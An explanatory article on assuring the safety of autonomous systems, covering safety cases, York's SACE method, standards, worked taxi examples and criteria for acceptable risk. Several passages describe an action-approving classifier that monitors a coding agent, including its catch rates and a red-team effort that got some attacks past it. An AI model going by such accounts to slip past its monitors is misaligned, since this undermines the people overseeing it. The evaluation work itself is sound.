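# Safety assurance for autonomous systems, and the mix of regulation, standards and voluntary measures that manages their risk

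## What autonomous systems are and what assuring their safety means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, inspection drones, crewless ships and software agents that run commands on a computer. Safety assurance is the work of using argument and evidence to justify confidence that such a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, but these usually have a trained person at the controls, and much of the method relies on that person. Without one, a developer has more to demonstrate and more questions to answer from regulators, customers and insurers.

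### Who decides, and who watches

Whether a system is autonomous depends on who makes each decision and who supervises it. Section 1 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives an unusually clear definition that covers both. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment, not an individual, controls its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that steers itself while its driver watches the road meets only the first condition. The section was not yet in force when the Act became law.

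*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, includes even systems that a human must monitor and sometimes override, provided the developer writes down who is responsible for what. For software agents, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) grades autonomy by the human's role, from an operator who commands each sub-task to an observer who monitors and can intervene. An agent at the observer grade, the highest, would fail the British test if its observer stood ready to step in at once. So the word "autonomous" alone doesn't specify how much a human oversees a system or intervenes in it. INSYTE, a classification framework from the University of York, scores independence from intervention and independence from oversight separately, which seems the right approach.

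Robotaxis can operate with very little human supervision. In February 2026, the American company Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time (Waymo, 2026). That is one hour of an agent's time for roughly every 340 miles, far too little to supervise individual decisions. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says that these agents advise and do not drive, and that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators about the practice, describes the help as including "approvals" in confusing situations, so a car that waits for one is not deciding alone, even if nobody else is steering.

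Drones that inspect underground mines cannot use satellite positioning, and their radio link may drop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which engineers concentrated on one autonomous function of such a drone, its ability to retrace its path and land when something fails.

The software example is Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It used to ask the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, from August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's non-enterprise plans default to having a classifier, rather than the user, approve each action. The classifier is a second program that blocks actions it classifies as destructive or irreversible.

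### Hazards, risks and the limits of operation

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For the mine drone, flying too close to a rock face is a hazard. The most likely result may be a broken drone, but the worst that the project's engineers considered was a fire or explosion, so a sensible assessment has to consider severity as well as likelihood.

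An autonomous system's own decision is often part of the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues therefore describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment and a decision. For example, suppose an office delivery robot nears a blind corner while a person approaches from the other side. If the robot decides to keep its speed, danger arises even though nothing has broken.

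The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and times of day, in which a developer has designed the system to operate. A claim that the system is safe applies only under those conditions. The self-driving test in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* likewise depends on the location and circumstances of travel, so a vehicle may pass it for some roads but not others.

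When a system cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. For the drone, this means landing at the end of its retraced path. Claude Code does something roughly equivalent when it goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A taxi that halts on a level crossing has not reached a minimal risk condition, because a train could hit it.

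Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements, and the picture of the world behind them, are the right ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office description that includes "walls" but does not mention what they are made of. A robot could pass every test of wall detection and still drive into a translucent partition, which some sensors, including lidar (laser ranging), cannot detect. In that case, verification succeeded but validation failed. The same applies to a shuttle bus whose designers listed "people" without distinguishing children from adults.

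### Assurance, safety and compliance

Safety is a fact about a system and the place where it works, while assurance concerns whether people have good reason to believe that the system is safe there. A drone that nobody has analysed might fly for ten years without hurting anyone, even though nobody had good reason to predict that. Extensive test results can also support a false claim. Simon Smith, writing in the University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022), describes safety assurance as confidence "that enough is being done to reasonably prevent harm", which leaves open how much is enough and who decides.

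Complying with a rule is also different from being safe, because the rule may cover only part of the danger. The British Act defines the two separately. A vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it runs an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle driving at the speed limit past a school in fog might be travelling legally but not safely.

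Assurance can become a compliance exercise. Developers usually set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Understanding* (2026) warns that these documents are losing touch with the understanding that engineers need, or have already lost it. It proposes generalising a principle from British nuclear regulation, that the people who decide to deploy a system should understand its risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility. This proposal is normative and does not measure how bad the problem has become. The principle is still a useful test, because a company that generates its safety documents automatically could satisfy a checklist even if its decision-makers did not understand the risks well enough.

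### Why autonomy strains conventional assurance

When a component fails in an ordinary car, the driver may still steer onto the verge. Conventional assurance relies on the driver to do this, often without saying so. Without a driver, the system has to detect the problem and reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Hawkins and colleagues build this requirement into the top level of their argument by asking for one claim that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and another that it stays safe outside it, including when it leaves that context unexpectedly.

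The evidence for putting a person back as a supervisor is not encouraging. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The exact figures may not apply to working engineers, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers were not protecting their own projects, but the decline with repetition is harder to dismiss.

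Autonomous systems are also structurally difficult to oversee. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that common models of human oversight assume a process has identifiable points at which someone can step in. Checking every action of a software agent removes the autonomy that made it worth using, but a supervisor who looks only at overall patterns may not recognise a harmful one until the harm is done.

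Developers also cannot specify the environment completely. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that an urban street produces too many scenarios to list. An ODD rules many of them out, but some of those that remain will be ones the developer never identified, and so has neither assessed nor mitigated. Too coarse a description of the domain leaves out hazards such as the translucent wall. Adding detail can make the analysis intractable, since ten features with five possible values each already give almost ten million combinations, before considering the order of events. Hawkins and colleagues recommend expert review, simulation and comparison with field data, which reduce the number of unidentified scenarios but cannot show that none remain.

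Learned functions cause a deeper problem. Given the requirement "detect pedestrians", developers train a neural network on examples because no one can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, notes that a requirement describes objects by their meaning, while the network recognises them as collections of pixels. How to map one onto the other remains an open question. Verification against a requirement therefore provides less assurance, since the requirement no longer settles what the network should do with every input.

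A high accuracy score does not fill this gap. Troubitsyna and colleagues insist that safety is a property of the whole system, not of a machine-learning component. A vision network that misses one object in a thousand might be harmless if a second sensor detects the missed object, and lethal if nothing does. The seminar's participants doubted that whole neural networks could ever be verified by mathematical proof, though they reported successful experiments in verifying decision-making and path-planning components. They saw more promise in proving properties of the monitors that surround a network. Developers have some choice over how easy a system is to verify. Farrell and colleagues note that systems built on explicit rules are often easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better.

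Software also changes after release, and evidence about one version does not automatically cover the next. For example, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's Claude Code classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Although the new version was better overall, anyone relying on the old results for a particular attack could have been wrong. This is why Troubitsyna and colleagues want developers to update a safety case throughout a system's life. SACE itself covers only the work before deployment.

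This leaves gaps between the evidence a developer can gather and the claim the developer wants to make. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a further argument at these gaps. For instance, a developer who lists hazardous scenarios must also give reasons to believe that the list is sufficient. Farrell and colleagues say only that the assurance of autonomous systems is unresolved, which seems fair.

### Sorting the measures that make developers do the work

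This work is slow and expensive, so a developer in a hurry has reasons to skimp on it. Many measures discourage this, and they can be classified by who writes the rule, who checks compliance, when they check it, and what happens after a breach.

| Measure | Who writes the rule | Who checks | When | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British authorisation of a self-driving vehicle | Parliament and ministers | The government | Before use as a self-driving vehicle | No authorisation |
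| Guidance such as SACE | University researchers | Anyone the developer invites | During development | Nothing in law |
| An insurer's condition | The insurer | The insurer | Before cover starts, and at renewal | A higher premium, or no cover |
| A negligence claim | Mostly judges, through past cases | A court | After harm | Damages |

Guidance, insurance conditions and a company's own policies are non-regulatory measures, meaning that no statute or regulator compels them. One such policy is Anthropic's rule that the Claude Code classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the user's environment. Under co-regulation, the law sets duties and private bodies write the detailed rules or check compliance. In much European product law, for example, the statute requires a safe product, and a manufacturer can show compliance by following an industry standard.

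Legal rules also differ in how much they leave to the developer. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, for example by requiring two red brake lamps at the rear of a car. Compliance is easy to check, but the rule-maker has to know which means work, and for a learned driving function that knowledge barely exists. A performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the developer choose the means, as the British demand for "an acceptably safe standard" does. This suits new technology better, but someone must decide what counts as acceptable and find a way to measure it in an environment whose possible situations nobody can list in full.

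A management-based rule requires developers to analyse their own risks and follow their own plan for controlling them. For instance, a regulator might require a drone operator to assess the hazards of each mine before a flight and follow the precautions it has written down. Such a rule can work for systems that the regulator does not fully understand, because the people closest to the machine do the analysis. But those people also have a commercial interest in the result, and an inspector who reads only the paperwork may struggle to tell whether a well-written analysis was done carefully.

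## How a safety case is built and challenged

A safety case sets out a developer's reasoning so that others can follow it and look for mistakes. It needs an argument as well as evidence, because a report of ten thousand passed tests doesn't show why those were the right tests or what they could have missed.

Many older safety standards leave the safety argument unstated. An engineer grades how critical a function is, then picks safety measures from a table for that grade. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every resulting document without seeing why the measures make the product safe. The standard's implicit reasoning relies on assumptions, such as safety functions being fairly simple.

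Machine learning fits this scheme badly. The strictest grade allows a safety function to fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in a thousand and one in ten. Even the lowest of these rates is ten times the maximum that grade allows, so a developer who needs it has to base the safety argument on the whole system, including whatever catches the classifier's mistakes.

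### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces safety cases to British rules that followed the Windscale nuclear accident in the late 1950s. A later accident made them central to the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve earlier that day.

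Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this law, and an operator could not run a platform until the regulator had accepted its case. Cullen mainly wanted companies to satisfy themselves that their operations were safe. Inspectors had previously checked platforms against detailed rules, which revealed little about whether a company understood its hazards.

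An oil platform has a fixed location and a trained crew, but a developer of driverless cars has to make the same kind of safety argument for a machine that operates on public roads around untrained people.

### Claims, evidence and how engineers draw them

A safety case has five basic elements. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the taxi stops for pedestrians on unlit roads". Evidence is a concrete record, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Context specifies what a claim covers, such as which roads. An assumption is something taken as true without proof.

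Engineers can write a safety case as prose, but long documents full of cross-references are hard to follow. The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Many engineers therefore use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the paper describes as the most used graphical notation for safety arguments.

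A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top. Rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the argument steps that divide a claim into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished, so a reviewer can see where support is missing. A small black square marks a point that needs a separate argument for confidence, such as the completeness of a list of hazards.

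Engineers can also reuse the structure of an argument by using a GSN pattern, which has blanks for the system's name, hazards and evidence. Patterns save work and help prevent omissions, but filling in the blanks does not make the claims true.

### York's method, stage by stage

The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues provides such patterns for autonomous systems and describes the work needed to fill them in. Each of its eight stages ends with a piece of the argument. The table lists the other main inputs and outputs.

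| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The concept of the system | Its autonomous capabilities, a model of its operating domain, and its operating scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The domain model and operating scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions and a checked list of hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The operating context, the hazardous scenarios and a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safety requirements for the whole system, and tighter operating limits for certain conditions |
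| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above and the proposed design | Requirements for each part, with reasons why they keep the original intent |
| 5. Design | The requirements for that level and a documented design process | A design, a log of decisions and a review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The design and the domain model | An analysis of possible failures, with design changes or new requirements |
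| 7. Operation outside the context | The domain model, a description of conditions beyond it, and the risks that stakeholders accept | Tests of whether the system recognises its limits, and a strategy for minimising risk beyond them |
| 8. Verification | The requirements, operating context and safe operating concept | A verification strategy, a plan, a log and results |

Stage 2 differs most from conventional hazard analysis. At each decision, engineers compare the real state of the world with the system's representation of it, then consider every option open to the system. For example, a car entering a roundabout may hit a cyclist it fails to detect. It may also detect a cyclist who isn't there and stop unexpectedly, and a following driver may run into it. An analysis that looked only for missed objects would overlook this second collision.

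The requirements from stage 3 describe behaviour that an outsider could observe, such as the distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead. Engineers then repeat stages 4 to 6 for each level of the design, from the vehicle down to its subsystems. A late discovery can send them back to the beginning. For example, they may learn that the chosen camera performs badly in low sunlight, a hazard nobody could have identified before choosing it. Adding a second, identical camera would not help, because the same light would impair both.

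In stage 7, the system needs a practical way to recognise its limits. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but treats 12 km/h as its limit to allow for measurement errors. Handing control to a person at the limit may not be safe. Hawkins and colleagues note that human drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over.

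Verification can use tests, including simulated ones, or mathematical proof. Tests can involve the real system but cover only a sample of situations. A proof covers every situation in a model, but the model may differ from the real system. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using proof with caution and combining it with testing. Version 1.1 of the method, published in July 2026, mainly revised the documents and argument pattern for this stage, so the rest is largely unchanged since 2022.

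SACE does not cover the development of individual components. When SACE produces a safety requirement for a machine-learned component, developers can use its companion, *Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), also from York. AMLAS turns that requirement into requirements for the data and the model, then covers data collection, training, verification and installation in the wider system. The resulting argument and evidence go into the main safety case below the original requirement.

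Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that AMLAS relies mostly on manual work and does not fully address systems that keep learning in use. Producing its evidence is also expensive, because developers have to justify the quality of their data as well as the performance of their model.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover

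SACE explains how to build an argument. For help deciding what the argument must cover, developers can use UL 4600, a standard from the American body Underwriters Laboratories, and ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Their legal weight depends on the jurisdiction.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes UL 4600 as centred on claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes behind it. The standard covers topics such as the reliability of development tools and the company's safety culture. ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on design, verification and validation, including risk criteria, validation measures, layers of verification, cybersecurity and monitoring after deployment.

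UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 overlap, but they direct attention to different weaknesses. A reviewer using UL 4600 to assess a pedestrian detector would ask whether the software that labelled the training images was trustworthy, while one using ISO/TS 5083 would ask how the design, the tests and the later monitoring fit together. A developer has good reason to use both, since a well-tested detector may have learned from bad labels, and good labels do not ensure that anyone will notice when its performance declines.

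### A pedestrian on an unlit road

A fictional driverless taxi operates at night at up to 60 km/h. Some of the roads it uses have no street lights, so its developer relies mainly on lidar to detect people. The table follows one branch of the taxi's safety case from the top claim to the evidence. All the figures are illustrative.

| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | The taxi is acceptably safe in its operational design domain |
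| C1 | Context | The domain includes unlit roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, and wet but not icy surfaces |
| S1 | Argument | Consider each hazardous scenario in turn |
| G2 | Claim | The risk of hitting a pedestrian who is crossing an unlit road is acceptably low |
| G3 | Claim | The taxi stops short of any pedestrian who is in its path when it is 45 m away |
| G4 | Claim | The detector recognises that pedestrian at 45 m |
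| G5 | Claim | Braking starts within 0.5 seconds of detection |
| G6 | Claim | The brakes slow the taxi by at least 5 m/s² on a wet road |
| A1 | Assumption | Pedestrians' clothing reflects at least 10% of the lidar's light |
| E1 | Evidence for G4 | Detection tests with people and dummies at night |
| E2 | Evidence for G5 | Timing records from the driving software |
| E3 | Evidence for G6 | Brake tests on wet roads |

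The 45 m in claim G3 comes from a calculation. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the taxi travels 8.3 m during the half-second delay and another 27.8 m while braking. It therefore stops in about 36 m, which leaves a margin of 9 m.

Claim G3 doesn't fully establish G2. A pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van only 10 m ahead, and a taxi travelling at 60 km/h can't stop in that distance, however good its detector is. The developer needs another claim for such cases, perhaps that the taxi slows down wherever parked vehicles hide the pavement. A diagram of the argument makes this gap easier to see.

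Claim G4 concerns a learned component, so the developer would use AMLAS to support it. They would have to show that the training data included people kneeling, pushing bicycles or using wheelchairs in the dark, and that the test data were kept separate. E1 would then contain results for those groups as well as an overall average.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose the taxi is later slow to brake for a pedestrian in a soaked black coat. Engineers find that the coat reflects only 2.5% of the lidar's light. In tests, the lidar had detected people up to 50 m away when their clothes reflected 10%. The returning light weakens with the square of the distance, so a quarter of the reflectance halves the range to 25 m.

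At 60 km/h, the taxi would use a third of that distance before it began to brake, and would still be travelling at about 38 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. Every test result in the safety case remains true, but the results don't support claim G4 for everyone who might cross the road, because all the test subjects wore clothes with a reflectivity of at least 10%.

The developer could immediately limit the taxi to 35 km/h on unlit roads. At that speed it would stop in about 14 m, leaving a margin larger than the original 9 m even with the shorter detection range. SACE calls this kind of restriction a reduced operating domain. Removing unlit roads from the operational design domain would be simpler but would make the service less useful.

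A longer-term solution might be to add a thermal camera, which detects body heat, but this introduces another assumption. Adler and Klaes discuss an infrared camera that detects workers only if their body heat remains visible through their clothes, so an employer might have to restrict what they wear. A taxi company can't control what pedestrians wear, so its engineers would need to test the camera with people in heavy coats. They would also need to test it on warm evenings, when a road may be nearly as hot as a person.

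The change affects many parts of the safety case. The new camera can fail in new ways, the detector needs new training data, and the timing tests may no longer apply. Claims about cyclists may rely on the same assumption about clothing. *ACCESS* (2024) reports that practitioners mostly trace the effects of such changes by hand, sometimes without any record of which claims depend on which evidence. The developer should also ask why reviewers accepted the 10% figure. The domain model probably listed "pedestrians" without describing their clothes.

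### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. Before launch, someone could have written the defeater "unless the pedestrian's clothing reflects less than 10% of the light" next to claim G4. The developer would then have had to find out how common such clothing is.

A rebutting defeater, such as a test in which the taxi hits a dummy, directly opposes a claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if all the dummies wore pale clothes, the tests give little reason to believe that the detector works for dark clothes, though it might. Yu and colleagues explain that an extension of GSN lets engineers draw either kind of defeater as a challenge and mark an element as defeated. A developer can answer a defeater with evidence, change the design, narrow the claim, or openly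 accept the remaining risk.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends actively searching for defeaters, including whole counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. It also sets a stricter standard of reasoning than most safety cases do. The smaller claims should, as far as possible, guarantee the larger one rather than just make it more likely.

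The method restricts each argument step to one of five types, which the taxi can illustrate:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, for example by turning "safe around pedestrians" into "stops short of a pedestrian 45 m away".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as a claim about a test car with the same hardware and software.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as G3 splits into detection, timing and braking.
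- Calculation derives a result from numbers, such as the stopping distance.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test report or other record.

A side claim explains why a step in the argument is valid. Evidence from the test car supports a claim about the taxi only if the two are equivalent, so the developer has to state and support that equivalence too. This makes the case longer, but it reveals assumptions that could stay hidden in a looser argument.

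Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This seems unattainable for a car on open roads, where new information arrives every day, but it is useful to work toward. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), they also argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. A developer who reports "95% confidence" still has to explain which doubts remain.

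Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, applied the method to Wayve's AV2.0 driving system. AV2.0 uses one neural network for the whole driving task, so its developers can't divide the argument neatly between detection and planning as the taxi example does. The researchers instead divided it by development process, identifying 15 activities across requirements, testing and operation. For each activity, they considered the people, machines, methods, materials and environment involved, and how to measure the quality of each. This produces at least 150 smaller cases before anyone adds a defeater.

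The published example covers only part of this structure. Its evidence for the quality of testing staff is résumés and reports that check them against competence criteria, and its evidence for monitoring is largely documented procedures and audits. None of its tables contains a worked defeater, although defeaters are the method's main innovation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative measures can't yet support complex evidence, and they leave automatic generation of the diagrams to future work.

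The framework could help a company notice, for example, that nobody has checked the test equipment. But a complete list of development activities can leave out hazards. Qualified testers with audited procedures could still have missed the black coat.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. In the taxi example, they would test the darkest coat they could find rather than keep adding tests with ordinary clothes.

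Defeaters are the most direct reply to Leveson, and SACE's searches for hazardous scenarios and failures also push engineers in the direction she favours. Neither fully solves the problem. If the people who write a safety case also choose its defeaters, they may list only those they can easily answer. Defeaters are a much stronger reply when someone who gains nothing from approval looks for them.

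*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) says that many car developers still leave the safety argument until the end of development. By then they have collected most of their evidence, so they tend to build the argument around what they have. Developers can instead build the argument alongside the system, with a preliminary version after the first requirements, an interim version after the initial design, and an operational version with the full evidence before use. If the taxi's developers had written claim G4 before planning their tests, they would have been more likely to ask what the dummies should wear.

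Leveson has also criticised GSN itself. Chen and colleagues summarise her objection: the notation organises an argument without establishing whether its content is valid. They add that this applies to other notations too, which seems right. GSN can reveal missing support, but a false assumption looks the same in a diagram as a true one.

The best-known failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had largely prepared, was supposed to have identified such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included the fire hazard that the review linked to the loss of the aircraft. The people involved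 assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written within the organisation that used the aircraft. Who writes the document probably matters more than what it is called. People who know the machine are more likely to recognise an implausible claim, and they can act on what they learn.

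Long documents also weaken scrutiny. Yu and colleagues describe how reviewers who have to find an argument in hundreds of pages may check its presentation instead of its substance. They tested whether four language models, since overtaken by newer ones, could help. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Automated review may improve, but if a company also generates its safety cases automatically, a flawed argument could pass through both steps without anyone examining it. For this reason, outside reviewers with time and access remain important.

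Haddon-Cave's advice to keep cases short is hard to reconcile with a framework that starts at 150 smaller cases. Splitting a case into modules may help, since a reviewer could study the pedestrian argument without reading the rest. But the black coat affected several claims, and a reviewer who read only one module could miss that.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most publications on safety cases offered opinions or explained how to write one, without testing whether they worked. Recent research on autonomous vehicles has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues show that their framework can organise a case for AV2.0, but they do not compare its safety with that of a system developed another way.

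The offshore industry adopted safety cases alongside other reforms. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, and new rules required emergency valves on pipelines. A fall in accidents after 1992 would therefore not show how much safety cases had contributed.

Serious accidents are also rare, and companies that write careful safety cases may be more careful in general. If a company cancels a dangerous product because of its safety case, the benefit never appears in accident statistics. The Nimrod accident shows that an organisation can accept a badly flawed case, but one accident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

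There is also little evidence about the newer methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites an earlier study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a case. The sample is small, and low use does not mean a method fails, but it leaves little practical experience to learn from.

The lack of good evidence that safety cases work is a reason not to treat an accepted case as proof of safety. It is a weak reason to stop writing them, since a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe even if nobody requires a document. Researchers could learn more by planting known errors in realistic safety cases and counting how many of them reviewers find, with and without a search for defeaters. This would show whether the search helps reviewers catch bad assumptions, though not whether it reduces accidents.

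## Deciding how safe is safe enough

The top claim in a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. Supporting that claim requires first setting an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards often leave this choice to the developer. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) notes that ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that can arise even when no component has failed, gives no guidance on setting numerical criteria.

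Four criteria dominate the debate, and they can give different answers about the same vehicle.

### One fleet, four criteria

A hypothetical fleet of 2,000 driverless taxis covers 100 million miles a year in one city. The table shows how many people are killed or seriously injured each year in collisions involving the taxis, and how many would be if human drivers covered the same miles on the same streets. All the figures are illustrative.

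| People harmed | Average drivers | Careful and competent drivers | The taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 36 | 34 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 70 |

British safety law traditionally asks whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a mine. A developer must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent, which engineers often write as

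$$C > D \times B,$$

where *C* is the cost, *B* is the value of the harm prevented and *D* is a disproportion factor greater than one. Some risks are intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. The Health and Safety Executive's guideline limit for members of the public is a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. If the city has half a million residents, the average resident's chance of becoming one of the 24 pedestrian casualties is about one in 21,000, so the taxis pass this first check.

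Suppose the only remaining measure is to fit the taxis with thermal cameras, which would prevent six pedestrian casualties a year. If preventing each casualty is worth £500,000, the annual benefit is £3 million. With a disproportion factor of three, the developer must spend up to £9 million a year. The cameras cost £6,000 per taxi a year, or £12 million in total, so the taxis pass without them. If the price falls to £4,000, the total is £8 million and taxis without cameras fail. They also fail at the original price if the factor is five. ALARP therefore keeps pressure on developers to improve safety, but whether the taxis pass depends on a factor that the law does not fix.

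A positive risk balance means that the system causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition of approval in its 2017 guidelines. If *f* is how often each type of harm *i* occurs and *s* is its severity, the test is

$$\sum_i f_i^{\text{system}} s_i < \sum_i f_i^{\text{human}} s_i.$$

If every casualty counts equally, the taxis pass easily, with 70 casualties against 100 for average drivers.

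Absence of unreasonable risk requires the remaining risk to be no higher than some limit. ISO 26262, the car-industry standard for electrical and electronic failures, bases that limit on "valid societal moral concepts", which gives engineers no number to aim for. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, more specifically defines risk as unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" (quoted in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). The taxis fail this test, with 70 casualties against 60.

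Parity with a competent and careful human driver leads to the same comparison if the developer measures it by casualties. But a developer can also compare behaviour in particular situations, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, and both the taxi and a human driver can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react needs about 30 m to stop, while a taxi that reacts in half a second needs about 21 m, so only the taxi stops in time. The taxi could still hit more pedestrians over a year than a human driver would, perhaps because it sometimes fails to recognise them in the dark.

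### The human benchmark in the UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News (2026) reported that the new regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month, but a British government paper from the same month gave the expected date as early 2027.

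*Automated vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft regulation's benchmark, which requires the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The January draft also requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If regulators read "unreasonable" as Regulation No. 157 does, the second requirement adds little to the first.

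The draft calls the benchmark a "general concept". According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers compare their system with a model of a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or combine approaches. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice, but the guidance would not favour any approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates were still discussing revisions to the guidance in September 2026.

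This flexibility suits different designs, but it also gives a manufacturer a reason to choose a slow reference driver. In the braking example, a driver who reacts in 0.9 seconds would stop in about 26 m. If the pedestrian were 28 m away, this driver would avoid the collision, but the one who takes 1.2 seconds to react would not. A system that hit the pedestrian would therefore do worse than the faster driver but no worse than the slower one.

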